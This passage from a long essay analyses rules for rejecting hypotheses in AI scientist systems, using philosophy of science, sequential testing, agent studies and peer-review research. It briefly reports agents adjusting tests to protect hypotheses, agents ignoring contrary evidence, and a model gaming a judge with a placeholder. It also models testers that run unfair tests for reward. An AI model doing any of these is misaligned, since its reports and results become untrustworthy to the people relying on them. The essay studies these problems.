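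Popper was also strict with people who defend theories. In *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) accepts that nobody can conclusively disprove a theory, because its defenders can always blame the experiment. He therefore bars ad hoc rescues, allowing defenders to add an auxiliary assumption only if it makes the theory easier to refute. For example, they can claim that K loses half its strength after two weeks in the fridge, because anyone can check it. Saying that something must have been wrong with the flasks is generally not allowed, although Popper lets scientists attribute a measurement they can't repeat to error.

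It can be hard to tell which rescues are ad hoc. Popper's example of an ad hoc rescue was FitzGerald and Lorentz's hypothesis that moving objects shrink slightly, which explained why Michelson and Morley had failed to detect the Earth's motion through space. Popper wrote that the hypothesis had no falsifiable consequences, but later admitted in a footnote that this was a mistake. An automated arbiter will presumably make such mistakes too.

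Mercury's orbit is a bigger problem for Popper. For decades, astronomers kept finding that it didn't match Newton's theory, so by Popper's standard they should have counted the theory as refuted long before Einstein replaced it. But if they had dropped it in the 1860s, they would have had no good way to predict the orbits of the other planets.

### Kuhn's defence of stubbornness

The historian Thomas Kuhn thought the astronomers behaved as scientists normally do. In *The Response to Crisis*, a chapter of his 1962 book, he argues that scientists don't treat even severe and prolonged anomalies as counterexamples. Once a theory has become a paradigm, the framework in which a whole field works, scientists reject it only when they have an alternative.

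Kuhn also thought this resistance was useful. *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* argues that it keeps scientists from being easily distracted, and that people notice anomalies only if they know precisely what to expect. But expectations can also hide anomalies. Kuhn describes an experiment in which the psychologists Bruner and Postman briefly showed people playing cards, including impossible ones such as a red six of spades. At first people almost always named the impossible cards as ordinary ones, without hesitation. Even when they saw the cards for forty times as long as they needed to recognize normal ones, they misidentified more than a tenth of the impossible ones.

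If Kuhn's account is used as a rule, a bad theory can survive indefinitely when nobody looks for a rival. The rule also gives K little protection, because K isn't a paradigm and already has an obvious rival.

### Earning the right to a defence

Lakatos, in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, tried to work out when it is reasonable to keep a theory that has failed tests. PhilPapers' *Imre Lakatos* describes his approach as partly a synthesis of Popper and Kuhn. In his account, scientists work in research programmes, each with a hard core of laws that they don't give up and a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses that they may revise. A programme is progressive if the revisions predict something new and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if the revisions only explain away failures.

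Suppose the hard core is that K blocks an enzyme that B needs, and K fails in calcium-rich broth. The proposer suggests that calcium binds K. This revision is progressive if the proposer also predicts that removing the calcium will restore K's effect, and the prediction holds. Merely adding "except in that broth" would be degenerating.

Lakatos gave the example of William Prout, who proposed in 1815 that the atomic weights of pure elements are whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's measured weight was about 35.5, and more careful measurements didn't bring it closer to a whole number. About a century later, scientists found that ordinary chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37. If chemists had rejected every hypothesis that failed one test, they would have discarded a very good idea.

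But Prout's supporters could not have known that the wait would be worthwhile. Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary* gives the usual objection to Lakatos, that scientists can't tell whether a programme has begun to degenerate or is only going through a lull. A laboratory can partly avoid the problem by stopping funding for a hypothesis without declaring it false.

The psychologist Paul Meehl argues in *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990) that a theory deserves a defence after failing a test only if it has already made precise and unexpected predictions that came true. He calls this having "money in the bank". If K's proposer had predicted that K would slow growth by 24% to 26%, and the flasks showed 25%, the hypothesis would earn much more credit than if the proposer had correctly predicted only some slowing.

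Meehl had seen scientists tolerate too many failed tests. In *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, he complained that theories in "soft" psychology are usually neither refuted nor corroborated, and just fade away as people lose interest (Meehl, 1978). But his condition that a theory earn tolerance through past successes is hard on new hypotheses, which have none yet. They get no tolerance while researchers are still learning how to test them.

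### Rules a machine could run

A program could apply a version of each position:

| Based on | Rule |
|---|---|
| Popper | Refute the hypothesis when a failure recurs with a different reader and a different batch of K. Accept an excuse only if it adds a prediction that could fail. |
| Kuhn | Record failures as anomalies. Drop the hypothesis when a rival accounts better for its successes and failures together. |
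| Lakatos | Allow revisions, but stop after three in a row that produce no successful new prediction. |
| Meehl | Start with no credit. Each success that would have been unlikely if the hypothesis were false pays for one later failure. |

The numbers in the last two rules are arbitrary. Requiring a different reader and batch goes beyond Popper's wording, but reproducibility alone wouldn't be enough, since OPERA reproduced its faster-than-light neutrino result with the same loose cable.

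*EvoSCM* (2026) applies something close to Kuhn's idea. It describes an agent that keeps a population of competing causal models and revises them as evidence arrives, so a rival is available when one fails.

### The arithmetic of strikes

Suppose a true hypothesis fails each test 10% of the time, a false one fails 60% of the time, and the tests are independent. Each hypothesis faces ten tests:

| Hypothesis rejected at | True hypothesis survives | False hypothesis survives |
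|---|---|---|
| First failure | 35% | 0.01% |
| Second failure | 74% | 0.2% |
| Third failure | 93% | 1.2% |
| Fourth failure | 99% | 5.5% |
| Fifth failure | 99.8% | 17% |

Rejecting hypotheses after one failed test eliminates about two thirds of the true ones. Waiting for a third failure cuts this to 7% and lets through only about one false hypothesis in eighty. Most laboratories would probably accept that trade-off.

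The number of tests matters as much as the number of failures needed to reject a hypothesis. If the tester can run 30 tests instead of ten, a true hypothesis survives the third-failure rule only 41% of the time. Without a limit on tests, requiring more failures only delays the rejection of a true hypothesis.

Unfair tests do more damage. If one of the ten tests is impossible to pass, a true hypothesis survives the third-failure rule 77% of the time. With two impossible tests it survives 43%, and with three it never survives. Underpowered tests can also reject a true hypothesis. A K that slows growth by 25% fails the three-flask test about 35% of the time, so it survives ten such tests under the same rule only 26% of the time.

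The table also assumes that failures are independent. Suppose instead that a true hypothesis fails only when the reader is faulty, which happens in 10% of laboratories, and that a faulty reader spoils all ten tests. The average failure rate is still 10%, but a true hypothesis now survives 90% of the time under any of these rules, however tolerant, because it fails either all ten tests or none.

Passes can be correlated too. Suppose K does nothing, but 40% of batches contain a real antibiotic as an impurity. If all ten tests use the same batch, the false hypothesis survives 40% of the time, instead of the 1.2% expected if the tests were independent. *EvoBelief* (2026), which describes agents that learn rules about simulated worlds, similarly argues that repeated observations in one context add many supporting records but little independent evidence.

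### Weighing each failure

A count treats a failure in a superb experiment and one in a poor experiment as equal. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, developed a method that weighs each result as it arrives. For hypotheses, it could work like this:

1. Before each test, the arbiter writes down how likely the hypothesis is to fail if it is true and if it is false.
2. The hypothesis starts with a score of 1.
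3. After a failure, the arbiter multiplies the score by the chance of failing if false, divided by the chance of failing if true. After a pass, it does the same with the chances of passing.
4. If the score reaches 20, the arbiter rejects the hypothesis. If it falls to 1/20, the arbiter keeps the hypothesis. Otherwise testing continues.

With the 10% and 60% failure rates, each failure multiplies the score by 6 and each pass multiplies it by about 0.44. Two failures in a row bring the score to 36, which is enough to reject the hypothesis, and four passes in a row bring it to 0.04, which is enough to keep it. One failure and one pass leave the score at 2.7, so testing continues.

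These limits guarantee that the arbiter rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time and keeps a false one at most 5% of the time. The reasoning is the same as for POPPER's e-values, so the tester gains nothing by choosing when to stop. In this example the actual error rates are about 2% and 4%. A decision takes 5.6 tests on average if the hypothesis is true and 4.8 if it is false, whereas the third-failure rule takes 9.9 and 5.0. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that, when the choice is between two exactly specified hypotheses, no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average.

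The number of failures that should sink a hypothesis therefore depends on the tests. In the table below, the flask experiments compare a K that slows growth by 25% with a K that does nothing, and a non-significant result counts as a failure:

| Test | Fails if true | Fails if false | Each failure multiplies the score by | Failures in a row needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve flasks per group | 0.7% | 95% | about 130 | 1 |
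| The ten-test example | 10% | 60% | 6 | 2 |
| Three flasks per group | 34.6% | 95% | 2.75 | 3 |
| Impossible to pass | 100% | 100% | 1 | No number is enough |

One strike is right for the twelve-flask experiment if its auxiliary assumptions are secure, and wrong for the other tests.

Wald's method also includes much of what the philosophers wanted. It can't score a failure without a rival hypothesis that predicts how often failures should occur, which is close to Kuhn's demand for an alternative. A hypothesis with Meehl's "money in the bank" has a low score. Suppose K passes a risky test that a true hypothesis passes 95% of the time and a false one 5% of the time. Its score drops to about 0.05, and it would then take four failures in the ten-test example to reject it instead of two. Popper would have objected to keeping a hypothesis for good, because he thought anyone who stops testing "retires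 from the game". When a hypothesis reaches a score of 1/20, the laboratory should probably stop testing it only for now and spend its money elsewhere.

The method depends on accurate failure rates from the arbiter. If the arbiter records a 10% failure rate for true hypotheses on a test that no hypothesis can pass, two such tests will be enough to reject any hypothesis. The tester shouldn't supply these rates, for the same reason that it shouldn't set the smallest effect of interest.

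The arbiter must also score related failures together. If only a faulty reader can make a true hypothesis fail, two failures with the same reader should raise the score to at most 6, not 36.

### Agents that ignore failures

Most recent evidence suggests that current agents have the opposite problem and hold on to their beliefs too long. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) covers more than 25,000 agent runs in eight domains, including identifying unknown ions in a solution and working out the structure of a molecule. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the traces (the written records of their work) and revised a belief in response to a refutation in only 26%.

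These percentages come from 626 traces, not from all the runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models in the study, labelled the traces. Human experts checked 25 of them and agreed with about 96% of its labels. "Ignored" means the agent collected some evidence and never used it, whether or not the evidence contradicted anything. The 26% is a share of all traces, including those in which nothing refuted the agent's hypothesis, so it doesn't mean agents disregarded three quarters of refutations.

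The breakdown by model is more informative:

| Share of traces in which the agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised a belief after a refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Left a contradiction unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| Kept the hypothesis fixed and adjusted the tests | 13% | 17% | 4% |
| Ran several independent tests of one hypothesis | 13% | 2% | 6% |

The study compares the third row to the ad hoc rescues that Popper wanted to bar. The last row matters for any rule that rejects a hypothesis only after several failed tests, because an agent that rarely tests a hypothesis more than once will almost never reach a third failure.

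All three models are now old, but newer ones have similar trouble. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) edited the data behind benchmark questions so that the data supported a different answer. It tested agents including ones based on Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5. Only 61% of runs followed the new evidence, and 30% kept the original answer. A scientist might reasonably distrust data that contradict established biology, but most of the runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict.

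*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed agent runs and found 68 in which evidence against the agent's mistake appeared before the failure became visible. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven of these runs, and in 19 they acknowledged it but carried on unchanged. Because the study selected failed runs, its numbers don't measure how often agents ignore evidence in general.

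### Does this justify one strike?

It might seem sensible to compensate for inattentive agents with a harsher rule. Suppose an agent notices only one failure in three, at random, and the other assumptions are those of the ten-test example:

| Rule | Failures noticed | True hypothesis survives | False hypothesis survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strike | One in three | 71% | 11% |
| Third failure | One in three | 99.6% | 68% |
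| One strike | All | 35% | 0.01% |
| Third failure | All | 93% | 1.2% |

With an inattentive agent, the third-failure rule lets most false hypotheses survive, so a first-failure rule may well be the better choice. But an attentive agent with the third-failure rule keeps more true hypotheses and fewer false ones than an inattentive agent with the first-failure rule. If a laboratory adopts the first-failure rule to compensate for inattention and later gets agents that notice every failure, it will start rejecting 65% of its true hypotheses.

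Real agents also don't overlook failures at random. If they mostly miss failures that contradict what they already believe, as Bruner and Postman's subjects did, rejecting a hypothesis after one failed test will be harshest on unfamiliar ideas and will leave popular mistakes in place.

It would be better to make agents record every result and how it changes their beliefs. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) reports that a planning agent spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating its beliefs. Agents completed the full cycle from hypothesis to updated belief when they used a protocol that links every change of belief to a specific piece of evidence.

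*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* gives less reason to expect such fixes to work. It attributes 41.4% of the explained variation to the underlying model and only 1.5% to the scaffold (the software that prompts the model and runs its tools). It concludes that the reasoning itself needs training. But the study compared only two general-purpose scaffolds, and neither was built around recording changes of belief. A protocol can probably make an agent respond to a failed test, but the agent still has to judge how much that failure should count.

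## What does a harsh tester do to the proposer?

If a proposer learns from failed tests, a harsh tester will influence which hypotheses it puts forward. The proposer might look for better hypotheses, or it might develop timidity, a drift towards claims with little content because they are hard to refute.

Popper pointed out a trade-off between how specific a claim is and how probable it is. "K slows the growth of B by at least 20% in broth at 37 °C" is more specific than "K affects the growth of B". Whenever the first claim is true, the second is too, so the first can't be more probable, and more results would refute it. Popper thought scientists should accept this and prefer more specific claims. A proposer rewarded when its hypotheses survive testing has an incentive to prefer less specific ones.

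The loss of probability can be large. If a hypothesis makes ten independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only 35%.

### Bold and timid hypotheses

Suppose a proposer can put forward one of two hypotheses. The bold one is worth 10 points, has a 30% chance of being true, and faces ten tests because it makes many predictions. The timid one is worth 1 point, has a 90% chance of being true, and faces one test. The proposer earns the points only if the hypothesis is true and passes every test.

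If the tester never refutes a true hypothesis, the bold hypothesis earns 3.0 points on average and the timid one 0.9. If a true hypothesis has a chance f of failing any one test, these averages become 3(1 − f)¹⁰ and 0.9(1 − f). They are equal when (1 − f)⁹ = 0.3, which makes f about 12.5%. Above that, the timid hypothesis earns more.

| False-refutation rate per test | Bold hypothesis earns | Timid hypothesis earns |
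|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00 | 0.90 |
| 5% | 1.80 | 0.86 |
| 10% | 1.05 | 0.81 |
| 15% | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 35% | 0.04 | 0.59 |

A tester that counts every non-significant result as a refutation will easily refute more than 12.5% of the true hypotheses it tests. The rate is 20% at the conventional 80% power, and about 35% in the three-flask test of K.

A tester's incompetence alone may be enough to push the proposer toward timid hypotheses. In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, the default Experimenter agent tried to confirm 20 findings from published studies. It confirmed 70% of those that needed a simple test, 60% of those that needed adjustment for other variables, and 50% of those that needed several steps of analysis. The sample is small and published findings can be wrong, but the timid hypothesis would be the better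 choice even if these failure rates were half as high. The agent also failed more often on the more complicated findings, whereas the calculation assumes the same failure rate for both hypotheses.

A scientist whose reviewers penalise novelty faces much the same choice.

### What the calculation leaves out

Some omissions make the calculation too pessimistic about bold hypotheses. If the arbiter rejects a hypothesis only at its third failure, the bold one earns more until f reaches roughly a third. Failures that share a cause also hurt it less, and if one faulty reader causes them all, the bold hypothesis always earns more. The calculation gives no value to a refuted bold hypothesis, although its failure may save others from pursuing the same idea.

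The problem is worse when the tester chooses which hypotheses to test unfairly. In the earlier example, where the arbiter caught half of the unfair tests, the tester did best by testing a hypothesis fairly only if it was less than 40% likely to be true. The bold hypothesis starts at 30%, so its first test is fair. If it passes, it becomes 67% likely to be true, and the tester then earns more by making the other nine tests unfair. A true bold hypothesis has about one chance in 540 of surviving all ten tests. The timid one faces a single unfair test and survives it half the time.

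The number of tests a hypothesis takes may matter even more. With a perfectly fair tester, a laboratory that runs all ten tests of the bold hypothesis at once earns 0.3 points per test, compared with 0.9 for the timid hypothesis. Stopping at the first failure helps a lot, because most false hypotheses fail early. If each fair test catches 80% of false hypotheses, the laboratory runs about four tests of the bold hypothesis on average and earns 0.77 points per test. That is still less than 0.9, so where tests are scarcer than ideas, a proposer can have a reason to be timid even when the tester is fair.

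### Vague, narrow and repetitive claims

Timid proposers can change their claims in different ways, and a laboratory would need a different measurement for each:

| Change | Example | Possible measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Vaguer claims | "K affects the growth of B" | Show several readers the same invented result and see whether they agree that it refutes the claim |
| Narrower claims | "K slows the growth of one strain of B by at least 20%, in broth at 37 °C, within an hour of mixing" | Count how many strains, broths and temperatures on a fixed list the claim covers |
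| Less variety, or novelty collapse | Fifty precise hypotheses about close relatives of one antibiotic | Count the distinct mechanisms in a batch of hypotheses |

A narrow claim can still be risky if it makes a precise prediction, such as a slowing of 24% to 26%, and a proposer may narrow a claim because it has learned where the claim holds. Novelty collapse is harder to notice than vagueness because each hypothesis in the batch may look bold on its own.

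Counting mechanisms requires a rule for deciding when two hypotheses describe the same one. Byun, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several such rules in *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments*, using hypotheses that explain a biological finding as a chain of causes. They replaced only the first cause in each chain. A language model recognised 83% of the edited hypotheses as different mechanisms when given detailed instructions, but only 38% when given no criteria. Comparing embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning, detected 8%, and comparing word frequencies detected none. A laboratory therefore has to use the same rule before and after training, and a rule based on embeddings might miss a collapse altogether.

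To attribute any of these changes to the tester, the laboratory would also have to train two copies of the same proposer on the same questions, one against a fair tester and one against a harsh tester. The closest published experiments don't make that comparison.

### What proposers do under criticism

Byun and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and Merck also examined how a proposer responds to a critic. Both agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and worked on four proprietary cases in which an experiment had produced an unexpected finding. A separate model split the criticism into 332 demands and classified the replies. The proposer conceded 61% of the demands, answered 27% with a reason or evidence, partly addressed 9% and ignored 3%.

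A concession could mean withdrawing a claim, weakening it or correcting it, so a proposer that fixes a mistake has also conceded. The classifying model was told not to judge which side was right, so the 61% could reflect timidity, justified concessions or a mix of both.

Byun and colleagues then took five opening hypotheses in each case and reran the rest of the process with no criticism, one round of it, or five. Without criticism, the reruns always ended with the same mechanisms. After one round, they disagreed with each other in 58% to 76% of comparisons, depending on the case. Runs with one round also differed from uncriticised runs by 34.5 percentage points more than this disagreement explains. Going from one round to five added only 1.3 points.

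One round of criticism was therefore enough to change many of the mechanisms, and chance strongly influenced what replaced them. Nobody knows whether the replacements were better, because the true mechanisms haven't been established. Byun and colleagues also didn't measure whether the claims became vaguer or narrower, or whether each run ended with fewer distinct mechanisms.

Questions with known answers make it possible to tell good concessions from bad ones. In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had models answer science questions and then respond to a comment that challenged the answer, approved of it or asked for a check, but never revealed the solution. Alibaba's Qwen3-max answered 51% of the biology questions correctly at first and 49% after the comment. It corrected a wrong answer on 4.7% of the questions and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 7.0%, or about one in seven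 of the questions it had first answered correctly.

ReCrit trains a model with a different reward for each kind of change. Correcting a wrong answer earns 1 point and keeping a right one earns 0.6. Abandoning a right answer costs 1 point, but staying wrong costs only 0.1. The effect on a model with nine billion parameters, averaged over three benchmarks, was as follows:

| Training | Questions corrected | Questions spoiled |
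|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| ReCrit without its final step | 8.1% | 1.7% |
| Full ReCrit | 13.5% | 4.6% |

After the exchange, a separate model chooses the final answer. This step corrected more wrong answers but also spoiled more right ones. Training on final answers alone made the model change its answer slightly more often, with almost no net benefit.

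In this reward, the penalty for staying wrong most resembles a harsh tester. When Xu and colleagues raised it from 0 to 0.1, the model made more useful corrections, but at 0.4 useful corrections fell sharply and the model abandoned more right answers. A proposer that is penalized heavily whenever it stands by a rejected hypothesis may similarly learn to give in to any objection.

These models had to commit to an answer, so they couldn't be vague. The generator that Kenton and colleagues trained against a hostile critic also had to commit, because it received a negative reward if it failed to mark a final answer, and it couldn't choose its problems. But a scientific proposer can choose both what to investigate and how much to claim.

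### A strict judge that didn't cause timidity

One training experiment with a very strict judge had the opposite result from what the bold-or-timid calculation might suggest. In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to propose ideas for research questions taken from machine-learning papers. An idea earned 1 point if it matched the central idea of the paper the question came from, and 0 otherwise. Two "analyst" agents debated whether the ideas matched, and an "evaluator" agent decided.

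On 177 examples labelled by experts, this judge never accepted a bad match, but it accepted only 30% of the good ones. Salimi and colleagues chose this strictness because they thought rewarding a bad idea did more harm in training than failing to reward a good one. They found that adding too many critics and analysts made the judge more likely to reject good ideas, and the final version has no separate critic.

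Experts then rated ideas for 30 open research questions on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 2.83 | 3.43 |
| Effectiveness | 2.93 | 3.38 |
| Feasibility | 3.29 | 3.13 |

Some of the gain in novelty comes from selection, because the trained model wrote ten ideas for each question and submitted the one it considered most novel. But training also seems to have made its ideas more novel and slightly less feasible. When it wrote only one idea per question, a language model judge gave it 4.14 for novelty on one set of questions, against 3.77 for the original model, and 3.82 for feasibility, against 4.02.

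The calculation can explain this, because each idea was judged only once, however many claims it contained. If the bold hypothesis also faced only one test, a tester that wrongly rejected 70% of true hypotheses would cut its earnings from 3.0 to 0.9 points and the timid one's from 0.9 to 0.27, so the bold one would still earn more. In this model, false refutations make the proposer timid because bold claims face more tests. A safe, generic idea was also unlikely to match the central idea of a real paper.

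While developing the judge, Salimi and colleagues tried more than fifty sets of instructions and found that models exploited some of them with vague, generic or very long ideas. One model wrote a placeholder where its idea should have been. The judge, which had the real paper's abstract, filled in the idea itself and awarded the point. Vague claims can therefore be a sign that a tester is too lenient.

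### Paying for content

If every surviving hypothesis earns the same reward, the timid hypothesis earns more on average even when the tester is perfectly fair, because the bold one survives only 30% of the time. Bolder hypotheses must therefore earn larger rewards. For the bold hypothesis to earn more on average, its reward must be more than 3/(1 − f)⁹ times the timid one's, where f is the tester's rate of false refutations. That threshold is 3 times if the tester makes no false refutations, 22 times at a rate of 20%, and 145 times at 35%. A laboratory would probably do better to fix the tester than to offer such large rewards.

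It would also have to measure content, which has proved difficult in training language models to write factual answers. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a reward based only on the share of correct claims raised that share by 24.7 percentage points. The model also made more correct claims, so it wasn't simply saying less. But its answers beat the original model's in only 43.5% of comparisons, apparently because some of the facts were less relevant to the question.

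When detail was given much more weight, the model made 88% more claims than the original model and had a win rate of 45.7%. Combining the reward for correctness with one for relevance raised the win rate to 54.4%. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found the same weakness in other reward schemes. One rewards short answers, and another gives a higher reward to answers padded with true but irrelevant claims, even though it includes a small reward for relevance.

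A proposer rewarded for each claim could pad the hypothesis about K by adding that K is a white powder and dissolves in water. The laboratory should reward only predictions that would probably fail if the hypothesis were false, and someone other than the proposer should decide which predictions qualify.

### Paying for novelty

Asking the proposer for novelty can help. The system in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* instructs its Generator to propose something unlike the hypotheses it has already validated. With this instruction, the system found 18 statistically significant hypotheses about news headlines and 16 about deceptive reviews, compared with 10 and 9 without it. Without the instruction, the Generator kept returning to variations on the two or three most obvious patterns. The system did not reward its Experimenter for refutations,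 so novelty collapse can happen without a harsh tester.

A bonus for novelty is easier to abuse than an instruction, because the proposer gains by impressing whoever awards it. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, compared 26 pairs of research ideas, each containing the version that researchers had carried out and an untested rewrite. A judge that read only the text preferred the rewrite in ten pairs, and letting it retrieve related literature didn't prevent this. If novelty were measured with embeddings instead, a proposer that replaced "K blocks an enzyme" with "K damages the cell wall" and left the rest of a long explanation unchanged might earn no bonus for a completely different mechanism.

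If the laboratory awards the bonus only after a hypothesis survives testing, the proposer loses most of it to a harsh tester, but awarding it before testing lets nonsensical hypotheses earn it too.

At a false-refutation rate of 20%, the bold hypothesis earns 0.32 points and the timid one 0.72. An advance bonus of 0.5 raises the bold hypothesis to 0.82, while novel nonsense earns 0.5. At a rate of 35%, the bonus must be between about 0.545 and 0.585 to keep the bold hypothesis first and nonsense last. The bold hypothesis then earns only 0.04 points more than nonsense, so the proposer gains almost nothing by checking whether its bold ideas are plausible.

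### Explaining the verdict

A proposer can also do better if it learns why a hypothesis failed. In the same social-science system, the Experimenter normally returns a p-value, an effect size and suggestions for improvement. When it returned only "accept" or "reject", the number of significant hypotheses halved, from 18 to 9 for headlines and from 16 to 8 for reviews. The accuracy of predictions based on the hypotheses also fell on data from new sources, from 65.2% to 60.4% for headlines and from 85.1% to 76.8% for reviews. The comparison covers only these two datasets.

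For K, a verdict of "rejected" gives the proposer no reason to ask for a better experiment rather than weaken the claim. Suppose the tester instead reports that growth slowed by 9%, with three flasks in each group and a 95% confidence interval from −15% to 33%. The interval includes both zero and the claimed 20%, so the proposer can see that the test settled very little and ask for more flasks.

Explanations can encourage a proposer to narrow its claims, and the social-science system explicitly calls for this. After each test, the Generator can add conditions or address other possible causes. A narrower claim isn't necessarily a timid one. In one case, the Generator started with the hypothesis that forms at the bottom of a web page get few responses, then refined it to the more specific claim that horizontally centred forms with a soft shadow have a response rate 3.8 times as high. A company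 tested a design based on this claim on half of its page traffic and received 15,100 sign-ups, compared with 3,400 from the old design.

But the tester's explanation helps the proposer only if it is accurate. A tester rewarded for refutations has a reason to give whichever explanation the arbiter is most likely to accept, so the measurements in the verdict should come directly from the experiment's records.

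## What has peer review shown about harsh critics?

Scientists have worked under harsh critics for much longer than AI systems have. When a researcher submits a paper to a journal, an editor usually sends it to two or more reviewers, who are other scientists in the field. They look for faults and recommend whether to publish it. The author is the proposer, the editor is the arbiter, and the reviewer is a critic who also does part of the tester's job by demanding new experiments when needed. Funding agencies choose among research proposals in a similar way.

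Reviewers have some of the same incentives as a tester rewarded for refuting hypotheses. A reviewer needs only a few minutes to request an experiment that may take the author months. Some reviewers compete with the author for jobs, grants and space in journals, so they gain a little if the paper is delayed. Most journals don't tell authors who reviewed their work, so authors can't easily hold anyone responsible for an unreasonable demand.

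### Reviewer experiments

In 2011, the biologist Hidde Ploegh complained in *Nature* that reviewers for leading biomedical journals were demanding too much extra laboratory work. Some requests amounted to a new phase of the project. Others, called "reviewer experiments", wouldn't materially change the paper's conclusions even if they succeeded. Journals often took a year to accept a paper, which delayed doctorates and job applications. Petsko (2011) added in *The one new journal we might actually need* that the requested experiments often outnumber the original ones and take almost as long.

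Suppose a paper reports that K slows the growth of B by 25% in broth at 37 °C. A reviewer who asks for a repeat with a fresh batch of K is asking for a fair test, because an impurity in the first batch could have caused the slowing. A reviewer who asks whether K cures infected mice is asking about a different hypothesis. But if the editor won't publish until the authors have tested K in mice, the lack of a mouse result counts against a claim that was only about growth in broth.

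Ploegh also blamed editors, who often consulted four or five reviewers and seemed to assume that almost any request could be justified. If each reviewer has a 30% chance of making an unnecessary demand, two reviewers will make at least one such demand 51% of the time, and five will do so 83% of the time. An editor who adds reviewers but never overrules them therefore makes the process harsher.

Ploegh and Petsko wrote opinion pieces and gave no data. Ploegh claimed that multiple revisions rarely affect a study's overall conclusions, and later research partly supports him. In 2022, Liam Brierley and colleagues compared biomedical preprints, papers posted online before journal publication, with the versions journals published early in the Covid pandemic. The conclusions in the abstract changed in 17.2% of the papers about Covid and 7.2% of the others, and most of these changes didn't alter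 the main finding. The number of figure panels and tables also changed little, which suggests that large additions were less common than Ploegh and Petsko feared. However, the comparison leaves out papers that no journal published, and some authors may have posted their preprints after an earlier round of review.

These figures also can't show that the reviewers' requests were unnecessary, because a true conclusion will usually stay the same after a fair test.

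### Marking down novel proposals

Reviewers can also be harsh without asking for anything. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) studied a real grant competition at an American medical school, after arranging with its administrators to change how it worked. The competition received 150 short proposals for research on diseases of the hormone system. Each of 142 medical researchers scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, without knowing who had written them.

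To measure novelty, a librarian labelled each proposal with standard subject keywords. The researchers calculated how many of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in the published literature. After adjusting for the evaluator, the topic, the author's record and several features of the text, they estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of this penalty. Among the less novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

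The random assignment doesn't make this a randomised test of novelty, because nobody can change a proposal's novelty and leave everything else the same. Without the adjustments, the estimated penalty was only 0.25 points, with a standard error of 0.20, so the true penalty could easily have been zero. The adjusted estimate uses only 689 of the 2,130 scores, equivalent to about 50 proposals. Boudreau and colleagues argue that hidden differences in quality are unlikely to explain the penalty, since it generally grew as they adjusted for more factors. But they accept that highly novel proposals may really have been less promising on average.

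Their other main result is more secure because evaluators were randomly assigned to proposals. Evaluators whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose work was furthest from it. If rivalry were the cause, evaluators should have been especially hard on proposals that were both novel and close to their own work. Boudreau and colleagues found no sign of this, although with a standard error of about one point, their check could have missed a fairly large effect. They think experts give lower scores because they notice more flaws. If so, a laboratory's harshest critic isn't necessarily its least honest one.

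Other experiments suggest reviewers prefer safe projects. In *Peer review* (2022), scientists read mock comments on grant proposals, and a proposal's risks predicted their scores more strongly than its strengths did. Krieger and Nanda (2021) studied evaluators at a large drug company, who rated early-stage ideas on five attributes and then divided hypothetical money among them. Ideas they considered risky but potentially transformative tended to get less than safer ones.

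### Competing artists became more varied

These studies didn't vary what reviewers stood to gain from a rejection, but Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016) did in *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*. They had 144 people play a game in which they drew pictures on a computer and reviewed one another's work. In each round, players submitted a picture to one of several exhibitions and scored three pictures by other players from 0 to 10. Pictures with high scores went on display and earned their artists money. In one version of the game, every displayed picture earned a fixed amount. In the other, the successful artists shared the reward, so a reviewer could gain by keeping a rival out.

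According to The Conversation's *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*, Balietti's own account of the game, many reviewers deliberately gave lower scores to players who had chosen the same exhibition as they had. Under competition, reviewers also agreed with each other less and rejected more pictures. Balietti and colleagues collected 23,627 ratings from people outside the game to find out whether the stricter selection had improved the exhibitions. It hadn't, because competition caused more good pictures to be rejected, although more poor ones got in without it.

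Under competition, though, the artists' pictures became more varied and more innovative over time. If harsh, self-interested reviewing always pushed people towards safe work, the pictures should have become more alike. Outside ratings showed no significant increase in creativity, and Balietti warned in Times Higher Education that "more diverse does not mean better". But timidity is about what people attempt, and these artists attempted a wider range of things while their reviewers were treating them less fairly.

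The result is strong evidence that a harsh critic alone is not enough to make a proposer timid. It is weaker evidence that harsh critics are harmless, because sharing the reward changed the artists' incentives as well as the reviewers'. It gave artists a reason to stand out from their rivals, and we can't separate that effect from the effect of unfair reviews. Unusual pictures in the game also faced no more reviews than ordinary ones, whereas a bold hypothesis usually faces more tests than a timid one.

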